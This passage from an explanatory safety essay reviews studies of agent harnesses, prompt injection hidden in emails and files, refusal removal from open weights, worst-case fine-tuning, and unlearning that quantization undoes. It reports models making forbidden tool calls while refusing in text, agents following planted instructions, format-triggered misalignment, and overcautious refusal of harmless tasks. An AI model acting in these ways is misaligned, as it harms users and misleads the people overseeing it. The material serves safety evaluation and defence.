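Gupta and colleagues looked more closely at the step from words to actions. They wrote requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and two versions with tools, one of which put extra pressure on the model. Software then checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected data or making a change without authorisation. Their main measure is

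$$\Delta = \frac{\lvert\{t \in R : \text{the tool version of } t \text{ led to an unsafe call}\}\rvert}{\lvert R\rvert}$$

where $R$ is the set of harmful requests that the model refused in chat. Qwen3 14B, for example, refused about 289 of 384 requests in chat. With tools and no extra pressure, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, or 52%. Because the measure leaves out requests that the model would have fulfilled in chat anyway, it isolates refusals that failed to carry over.

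| Model | Refused in chat | Refused in chat, but unsafe call with tools | Same, neutral system prompt | Same, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

The third column combines results from the neutral system prompt, the safety prompt and one that encouraged tool use. The safety prompt reduced the problem in every model, but by very different amounts. Encouraging tool use raised Mistral's figure to 49%. Command R's low figure is not very reassuring, because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. A company that got it to use tools more often might see a much worse result.

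Tools usually weakened the signal along the refusal direction in these models. The researchers restored it to its level in the chat version and reran the requests. The change prevented 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of the other models'. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call at all. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal seems to have more effect on whether a model makes a call than on whether the call is safe.

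The tool versions of the requests named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the model's ability to act. Some of the difference may come from the wording. The researchers also recorded only a single step and didn't carry out the tool calls.

A model can refuse a request in its text and carry it out through a tool call in the same response. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found 219 such cases across six models, even with a safety prompt in place. Anyone who read only the text would have counted them as refusals. Enforcing rules while the agents ran reduced information leaks in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls.

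### Instructions hidden in emails and files

Even if the refund agent's users are honest, a fraudster could send an email containing instructions for the agent, which would read them while doing a legitimate task. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack in *HarnessRisk* with 128 tasks. Each combined a harmless request from the user with a harmful instruction in something the agent would read, such as a message, document or settings file. The table shows how often the attack succeeded for the four models they ran in all three harnesses.

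| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two harnesses. A company that chose its model from tests in one harness could therefore pick the wrong one for another. The agents usually completed the user's task whether or not the attack succeeded, and in OpenClaw 59% of all runs were both useful and unsafe. GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw identified a concrete risk in 92.2% of runs, yet the attack still succeeded in more than half.

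The choice of model can still matter more than the choice of harness. In *ActBench* (2026), changing only the model changed the attack success rate by 84.3 percentage points. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, attacks succeeded at least 73.7% of the time in every harness, so changing the harness can't have shifted that model's rate by more than about 26 points. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that the harness affected the safety of stronger coding models more than that of weaker ones. A company that upgrades its model may therefore need to test its harness more thoroughly, even if the new model does better in chat.

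### How an average can hide the effect

The largest of these comparisons seems at first to contradict the others, because two of its three harnesses barely changed how often models answered safely. The October 2026 version of David Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports 60,112 evaluations of six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time on their own, 75.1% in ReAct, where the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, and 75.0% in a harness where a second call criticises the model's draft. The rate fell to 68.6% in map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

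But these averages combine changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score for resisting the user's opinion from 49.0% to 32.2%, but raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. Scores for the other three models with results changed by between −4.2 and +3.3 points. The average across all five rose by 0.4 points.

Averaging over different tests has the same problem. The harness with a critic raised truthfulness by 4.1 points but cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contained the answer. The critic's instructions to look for biased or unsafe answers may have made the models reluctant to draw conclusions the evidence supported. A refund agent with a similar critic might turn down valid claims.

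Question format can matter more than the harness. In a separate experiment with 4,400 evaluations, Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher for bias, 5.7 points higher for truthfulness and 19.6 points higher for sycophancy. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so some of the gap may come from the scoring rather than the models' behavior.

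Format also explains part of the loss under map-reduce. When that harness split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left the answer options out of the parts it gave the model. Restoring the options on 200 questions recovered 40% to 91% of the loss in four models, but none of it in Llama 4. An officer who sees a score fall inside a harness should therefore read the text the model received before concluding that the model has become less safe.

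Gringras's results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues because the two studies tested different things. Most of Gringras's questions were multiple-choice, and few were harmful requests that a model should refuse. His ReAct harness offered only a calculator, a notepad and a search of the question's own text, and the models used a tool in about 24% of runs. His tests didn't include an adaptive attacker. Lee and colleagues used working scientific harnesses and only harmful requests.

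The typical gap is also smaller than the headline figures. Across the 20 combinations of model and harness in Lee and colleagues' study, attack success with plain requests rose by an average of 9.5 points, or 3.5 points excluding DrugAgent. The refund company will run one model in one harness, so either average could be badly wrong for its agent.

### A harness can add safety

The same flexibility lets a company use the harness to make an agent safer. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, in which the model makes a plan, can check it for risks, and then either acts or calls a refusal tool that ends the task. When it checks, the model considers, for example, whether an action would be irreversible or expose sensitive data.

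With MOSAIC, GPT-4o refused 92% of harmful agent tasks and GPT-5 refused 91%. Neither had refused any before, but the original agents had no mechanism for refusing. The harm score, which measures how much harm the agents did on average, is a fairer comparison. It fell from 0.31 to 0.07 for GPT-4o and from 0.11 to 0.06 for GPT-5. However, GPT-4o also refused 19% of harmless tasks and GPT-5 refused 24%, up from none.

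The researchers also trained three smaller open-weight models to use MOSAIC, so those results reflect changes to the weights as well as the harness. Qwen2.5 7B's harm score fell from 0.18 to 0.09. Phi-4 started out very cautious, refusing 43% of harmless tasks. After training it refused 19%, and its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09. The explicit safety check seems to matter, because a version of Qwen2.5 that had the refusal tool but no separate check refused 59% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% for the full version.

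Protections in a harness sometimes work for several models. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes a safety harness developed by repeatedly attacking an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The same harness, unchanged, cut the success rate of hidden instructions from 32.1% to 0.9% on a different model, Qwen3.5 35B. The agent also completed slightly more of its legitimate work under attack, 63.4%, up from 60.9%.

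*EvoSafeHarness* (2026) points out that tight restrictions add little security to a model that already resists most attacks, and can make it much less useful, while a weaker model may need them. The refund company could start with limits that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as having the payment software reject any refund above $200 without a person's approval. Such a limit is part of the deployment, so the company has to rebuild and retest it if it changes its payment system.

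### Misbehaviour that survives only in agent tasks

Safety training can create a difference between chat and agent behaviour. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat in training and become broadly misaligned. They gave a model further safety training based on human ratings. According to Gringras's summary, this training did not prevent misalignment when the model moved from chat to agent tasks. Ordinary chat tests, which an assessor is most likely to run, would have made the model look safer than it was.

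Later experiments in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) suggest how this could happen. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. Under 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the figure rose to 22.3% when a system prompt required answers formatted as computer code. The model had apparently learned to limit its bad behavior to contexts that resembled the insecure code examples.

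In another test, GPT-4o was trained first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful conversations. This worked much better, but the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the code format, compared with about 0.1% without it.

These were chat questions, so they don't show that a harness would have the same effect. But many harnesses ask for output in a code-like format, which might be enough to bring out behaviour that safety training has suppressed in ordinary conversation. The risk is greatest if the model's training included code or agent tasks that rewarded cheating, so the officer should ask what those training data contained. The honesty tests should also run inside the harness, with questions in the format the agent normally receives.

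### Run the agent with a fake mailbox and fake money

The officer needs a copy of the whole agent whose actions can't reach real customers. Bai and colleagues used simulated services, cut off outside network access and reset everything before each run so that one task couldn't affect the next. The refund company can do the same with a fake mailbox, invented orders and a payment system that only records requests.

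To find out what the harness changes, the officer should send identically worded requests to the model with and without it and compare the results in pairs, as before. If the wording differs, the comparison will have the same weakness as Gupta and colleagues' study. The test also needs valid refund claims, emails with hidden instructions, and an attacker who adapts to the agent's answers. The officer should run each task several times from the same starting state.

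The score should depend on what the agent did. A simple rule can check the payment log for a refund to the wrong account, even if the agent declined the claim in its final message. Bai and colleagues used a judge model that read the full record of each run. In 89.7% of cases, it agreed with rules of this kind about whether an attack had succeeded. A judge model is useful for outcomes that are hard to define in advance, but a rule is safer wherever the company can write one. The officer should record separately whether the agent completed the legitimate task and whether it did any harm, because it can do both in the same run. Forbidden calls that the payment system blocked are also worth recording, since the next version of the harness may not block them.

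Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or control software changes. If the harness changes every week, the company could run a short fixed set of tests on each update and the full set whenever the agent gains a tool or permission. For example, an update that lets the refund agent change a customer's bank details needs the full set even if the weights and system prompt are the same.

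## Judge open weights by what modified copies can do

So far the officer has tested only the company's own copy of the model. The developer that published the weights also has to consider everyone else's copies. Thousands of people can download the same file, change it and run it in private, and a few may want help with hacking or weapons. The refund company would have to consider this too if it published its fine-tuned model.

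Once the weights are public, the developer's host-side safeguards no longer apply, and anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusal behavior. For the most serious kinds of misuse, the developer should therefore assume that both protections are gone and measure what the model can still do.

### What a host can do

| While the developer hosts the model, it can | After it publishes the weights |
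|---|---|
| Filter requests and replies | Each new user decides whether to run a filter |
| Monitor use for signs of harm | The developer can't see what anyone does with a private copy |
| Ban a user | The user can run the weights on another machine |
| Patch a weakness | The developer can publish a better version, but existing copies keep the weakness |
| Withdraw the model | The developer can delete its own download page, but not other people's copies |

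Filters now need less computation than they used to and refuse few harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an early version of Anthropic's filters on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude conversations. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer system that combines a light probe, which monitors every exchange, with a separate model as a second check. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all eight forbidden questions. Nobody found one that got even half the detail an unprotected model would give, but this doesn't show how many attacks succeeded on only some of the questions. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary queries and used 3.5% as much computation as its predecessor.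 If that predecessor used about as much as the 2025 version, the new filter would add less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

A host can also switch a model off. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

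The government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to another model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The new filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

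Four days after the suspension, Zhipu AI published the weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. If researchers found a comparable weakness in GLM-5.2, Zhipu could add a filter to its own service and publish a corrected model, and a government might force it to take down the official download. None of these steps would affect the copies people had already downloaded.

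### Copies without refusal are common

Because refusal depends on a few tokens and a few directions in the model's activations, people can remove it easily. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 models with refusal removed on Hugging Face in July 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The July figure is based on uploaders' own labels, so it misses unlabelled copies, and it doesn't show how many people use each model.

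Some of these copies come from the most capable open-weight models. Stokel-Walker found altered versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro and of GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next release. The maker of one altered GLM-5.3 claims the model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had explicitly advertised it for cyberattacks, but others with similar descriptions stayed up. A model without refusals doesn't automatically break the rule, because its maker may not have designed it for attacks. Stokel-Walker points out that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering finished copies to everyone. Stricter moderation could therefore reduce casual misuse, though it wouldn't stop a skilled attacker.

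Choosing a different open-weight model doesn't avoid the problem either. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 leading open-weight models and bypassed the safeguards of every one by modifying it, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

### Measure dangerous ability with refusal absent

A refusal test of the released version shows almost nothing about what a modified copy could do. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026), from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that nine leading models all scored between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether models decline harmful requests. Six of the nine have open weights, so anyone can remove their refusals.

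Refusal can distort tests of dangerous knowledge too. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and made it better at biology, it scored higher than human experts did.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, present software that measures this difference. It tests a model as released, removes its refusal in one of several ways, and tests it again. Each time, it estimates the model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying two measures:

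$$E = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy comes from a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge useful for building weapons or attacking computers. The software takes the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a model can't lower its score by refusing. Compliance is the share of requests the model fulfils from a separate set of 1,111 openly dangerous ones. The safety gap is $E$ without refusal minus $E$ for the released model.

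Dombrowski and colleagues tested ten chat models, five from the Llama 3 family with 1 to 405 billion weights and five from the Qwen 2.5 family with 0.5 to 72 billion. In biology, the Llama models' accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest to 85% for the largest, and removing refusal hardly changed it. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the altered copies complied with up to 95%. As an example calculation, the table applies the 5% and 95% limits to the smallest and largest models.

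| | Accuracy | $E$ as released (5% compliance) | $E$ without refusal (95% compliance) | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Llama, 405 billion weights | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The two models look about equally safe as released, but the larger one is clearly more dangerous once refusal is removed. The safety gap grew with model size in both families, so refusal tests are most misleading for the models that could do the most harm.

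The calculation probably understates the difference between small and large models. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing alone would score 25%. Corrected for guessing, the smallest Llama scores about 40% and the largest about 80%.

$E$ is still only a rough proxy. A model that answers multiple-choice questions well may not be able to guide someone through a long practical task. Multiplying the two measures also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless questions. If it is less accurate, $E$ is too high. Some ways of removing refusal made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, while others left their quality about the same. A developer who tests only a copy damaged in this way could underestimate what a less damaged one would do.

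In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with refusal removed. Meta said it had assessed the risk of chemical and biological weapons but did not report its methods or results.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Removing refusal reveals what a model can already do, but an attacker could also train it to be better at something dangerous. In worst-case fine-tuning, the developer tries this before anyone else can. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b.

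They imagined a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain an existing model but couldn't build one as good from scratch. To play this role, they first trained gpt-oss until it refused almost nothing. They then trained one version on specialist biology questions and web research, and another on 264 hacking challenges from public competitions.

For biology, they compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse. For cybersecurity, they used only the ordinary o3, which refused 0.7% of the time.

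| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Solving problems with unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
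| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

The biology training worked better than the cybersecurity training. Much of the gain in biology came from the model no longer refusing and making better use of the web, neither of which helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, and the retrained copy didn't try to browse in 74% of them. It mostly failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

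Repeated attempts could make up for some of this weakness. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. They considered this feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching published code for flaws, but risky on a live system, where the owner might notice. An attacker running a private copy also has no host who might notice hundreds of attempts at the same exploit.

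Before publishing the gpt-oss weights in August 2025, OpenAI considered both their absolute risk and the risk they would add beyond existing open-weight models. To judge absolute risk, it asked whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to reach the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity after such training. To judge added risk, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models, and on most biology tests at least one of them scored about as well.

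Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models they compared it with. They therefore probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, which makes their conclusion about added risk more convincing. But they may have underestimated its absolute danger, because they used fairly small training sets and a simple harness, and didn't restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

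METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had implemented all but one of these, a request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but didn't disclose them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not whether OpenAI had good reason to place o3 below High.

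METR's review also had a narrow scope. For example, OpenAI didn't ask it to consider a better-funded biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the weights. An attacker could start from that copy instead of from gpt-oss. This seems realistic, since many popular models on Hugging Face are derived from other models.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

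Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, on July 15, 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explained the decision to release it two weeks later. The company had run its own tests, given four outside organisations early access and carried out a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case capabilities. It had also tested variants with refusal suppressed.

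These tests covered more kinds of harm than OpenAI's did. One outside group looked at conversations with vulnerable users, for instance about self-harm, and another tested for scheming and sabotage. Inkling accepts images and audio as well as text, so the company also considered whether the added input types would make a harmful ability easier to use.

Thinking Machines based its decision to release Inkling mainly on its conclusion that the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The model card gives no scores for the variants with refusal suppressed, so readers cannot check that part of the assessment, but Inkling's general results make the conclusion plausible. On Terminal-Bench, a test of how well agents complete tasks on a computer, Inkling scored 63.8%, against 71.3% for Kimi K2.6 and 82.7% for GLM-5.2. An attacker who wanted a capable hacking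 agent would probably have chosen one of those other models.

The card also advises companies that use Inkling to add their own filters, because the model sometimes complies with harmful requests phrased as role-play or indirect questions. It recommends against relying on the model's refusals alone, especially in consumer products. If the refund company's model came with similar advice from its developer, the officer should find out whether the company has followed it.

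### Releases that add little to what is available

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied, to different degrees, on the argument that a release is acceptable if it adds little to what existing open-weight models allow. This argument has considerable merit. If a criminal can already download GLM-5.2, refusing to publish a weaker model does almost nothing to stop them and deprives everyone else of any benefits it would have had. The argument also leads developers to compare their model with real alternatives instead of assuming there are none.

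But a series of small additions can add up to a large one. Suppose $C_0$ is the best open-weight score on some test of dangerous ability, and developers accept any release that raises it by at most $m$ points. After $n$ releases, the only limit on the best score is

$$C_n \le C_0 + nm$$

which grows with every release. If the best score starts at 40% and each release adds 3 points, the seventh takes it to 61%. If a model becomes seriously dangerous at 60%, that seventh release crosses the line, although it added no more than any of the others. Its developer could truthfully say that the difference from the previous model was small. If the test has a margin of error of 5 points, the developer might not detect any difference at all.

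Wallace and colleagues warned about this problem in the gpt-oss study and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. Events since then support the warning. In August 2025, gpt-oss and o3 both scored zero without hints on OpenAI's simulated networks. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 on similar but separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI estimates that the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier in cybersecurity by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. A developer who compares a new model only with the latest open-weight models is therefore using a much more dangerous baseline than OpenAI did.

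The least cautious developer can also raise the baseline against which everyone else's releases are judged. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then released them under a permissive licence. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The model built working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders in April. Any developer with a slightly weaker model can now say that releasing it adds little to what GLM-5.3 already makes available.

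GLM-5.3 itself couldn't have passed such a test if it was well ahead of earlier open-weight models in cybersecurity. The argument can justify releasing a model that is clearly behind the best available one, but it gives little support for releasing one that would surpass it. For that, a developer needs evidence about absolute risk, such as a test showing that even a retrained copy can't carry out an attack from start to finish.

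It isn't yet clear how much harm GLM-5.3 has caused. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that by October 6, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (cited in Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but victims may take months to discover an attack, and they often can't tell which model the attacker used.

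Fixing the baseline at a past date would help with the problem of small steps. In the example, a developer who compared the seventh release with the best model from before the series would see a rise of 21 points. An absolute limit is stricter because it can rule out a release even when equally dangerous models are already public. Such a limit could have serious drawbacks and add little safety, so I don't expect every developer to accept it. But a developer that relies on added risk alone should at least state the date of its baseline, name the models in it, and explain whether it also removed those models' refusals and retrained them.

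### What openness offers in return

Thinking Machines argues that open weights let people adapt a model to their own work and inspect the choices its makers built into it. It also warns that without strong open-weight models, a few laboratories could hold most of the expertise. Running the weights locally can also protect privacy, as when the refund company processes its customers' emails without sending them to an outside AI provider.

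Safety research has also depended on open weights, since the experiments on the first few tokens and the refusal direction required access to the models' internal workings. Other researchers have turned open-weight models into defensive tools. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to check text against a safety policy, and the winners of a US government competition fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

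Host-side safeguards can hinder defenders. In July 2026 an attacker used AI agents to break into some of Hugging Face's internal systems. The company asked leading closed models to help analyse the logs, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so it used the open-weights model GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). A host's filter often can't distinguish an attacker's questions about an attack from a victim's, and open weights let both parties avoid that filter.

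A developer can offer some of these benefits without publishing the weights immediately. Thinking Machines Lab proposes giving a limited group monitored access first, then opening the service more widely, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. This gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have the same model. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview worked this way, and its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Comparable open weights arrived within five months, but the head start gave defenders a chance to fix flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first.

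Fine-tuning through the provider's own service is a possible intermediate stage. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, says this captures most of the benefits of openness. It carries more risk than ordinary access, because a customer could train the model to be more dangerous. The refund company would have kept the provider's monitoring, but it would have had to upload two years of customer emails to the provider's machines.

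## Choose protections that survive modification

A developer that publishes its weights can't rely on its own filters, and other people can remove the model's refusals. But the developer can still try to build protections into the weights that later changes don't easily undo. Such protections would also help the refund company, whose fine-tuning and quantization could unintentionally weaken its model's refusals.

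The developer can change the pretraining data or the finished model. The table lists the main approaches and the weakness to expect from each, given how it works.

| Approach | What the developer does | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Leaves dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data | A prompt or search tool supplies the missing facts, or the harm doesn't depend on particular facts |
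| Rewriting | Adds explanations, refusals or examples of good behaviour to the pretraining data | Later training data contains enough examples of the opposite behaviour |
| Unlearning | Trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge | The training only hides the knowledge, and a later change exposes it |
| Tamper-resistant training | Trains a finished model so that harmful retraining works badly | Somebody retrains it in a way that the developer didn't anticipate |

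### Keep dangerous knowledge out of training

The best evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, one on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons.

The pretraining data contained about 410 million documents, so the researchers first ran a quick search for 6,178 technical terms and immediately kept the roughly 92% of documents that contained too few of them. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then classified the rest to determine which to remove. This second step used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

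The word search caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant, so removing everything it flagged would discard a lot of harmless science. The researchers tried this strict version, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, and a weaker version that used the second check in the final part of training. The second check reduced the share of documents removed in that part from 9.4% to 5.0%.

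The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is fairly harmless but related to weapons. They excluded 405 of its 1,273 questions because three other models correctly answered them from the answer options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strictly filtered one 34.7% and the weakly filtered one 33.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no clear loss of ability in other subjects.

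The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier protections usually fail within a few hundred steps. Step counts can be misleading because the number of examples per step varies, but these runs also processed 160,000 examples, at least two and a half times as many as any earlier test in the paper's comparison.

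Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. The same training quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

Even so, 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain, and note that the WMDP tests and documents cost over $200,000 to make. That cost might deter an individual, but probably not a well-funded group.

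A filtered model can also use facts that somebody gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and supplied a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well on these questions, much like the unfiltered one. Adding Circuit Breaking made the filtered models resist using the passage, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

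This weakness matters most for agents that can search the web or read files. It may be less serious than it looks, because a person who can find the right passage might need little help from the model. A model that reads and combines many papers could still save that person a lot of work, so a developer that claims its model lacks dangerous knowledge should test it with search tools connected.

The provider of a closed model could use the same weakness by giving approved biologists access to a database of the missing material and withholding it from everyone else.

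O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false information about biological threats, hoping to block the real facts. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised scores on the biology tests. They suspect it made the models better at guessing answers in that subject.

### Unlearned knowledge can return

Filtering has to happen before or during pretraining, which is expensive to repeat. Unlearning is much cheaper because it starts from a finished model. The developer trains the model to answer badly on the dangerous subject while keeping its other abilities.

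Most unlearning methods seem to leave much of the targeted knowledge in the weights and change how the model uses it, so a model can answer badly and still have the knowledge. The November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues cites several studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the effects of these methods.

The knowledge can even return by accident. In the experiment with Zephyr 7B described earlier, Shang and colleagues found that training on harmless mathematics partly restored the unlearned biology within the first pass through the data.

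Quantization can have a similar effect without any training. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and co-authors tested unlearning methods that also try to preserve a model's usefulness. At full precision, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge the researchers had tried to remove. After 4-bit quantization, they showed 83% of it.

A likely reason is that these methods change each weight very little, to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. Suppose that unlearning moves a weight by $\delta$ and that quantization rounds to values a distance $s$ apart. If $\delta$ is smaller than $s$, the chance that the weight now rounds to a different value is about

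$$\Pr(\text{different rounded value}) \approx \frac{|\delta|}{s}$$

In the quantization section's example, the 4-bit values for a group of weights were 0.05 apart. If unlearning moved each of those weights by 0.002, only about 4% would round to a different value. The other 96% would round to the same values as they would have without unlearning. At 8 bits, the values are about 0.003 apart, so roughly 68% of the weights would round differently. This explanation is incomplete, because the few weights that do change at 4 bits move by a whole step, which leaves a noisy trace of the unlearning.

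A filtered model should be safer to quantize, since it has no earlier knowledge for rounding to restore.

### More durable unlearning through distillation

Distillation can leave hidden knowledge behind. In 2025 Bruce Lee and co-authors trained a new model to imitate one that had undergone unlearning. The old model's answers no longer revealed the dangerous knowledge, so the new model had little chance to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the models had at most 500 million weights and the attempts to restore the knowledge lasted at most 500 steps.

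In their experiment with the much larger Zephyr 7B, Shang and colleagues used one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* as the teacher. During the mathematics training, the distilled Zephyr's score was almost as stable as the teacher's, which rose from 24.6% to 25.2%.

However, Zephyr still scored about 32%, above the 25% expected from guessing, so some of its earlier knowledge may have survived. The only later training in this experiment was on mathematics, so the result supports a claim about accidental recovery but is weak evidence about what would happen if someone deliberately retrained the model on biology. Shang and colleagues also leave quantization to future work.

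The most durable method so far is to train a model without the material. For an existing model, distillation looks more promising than ordinary unlearning, but an assessor should ask for tests with deliberate retraining and with the quantization format customers will use.

### Train the model to resist change

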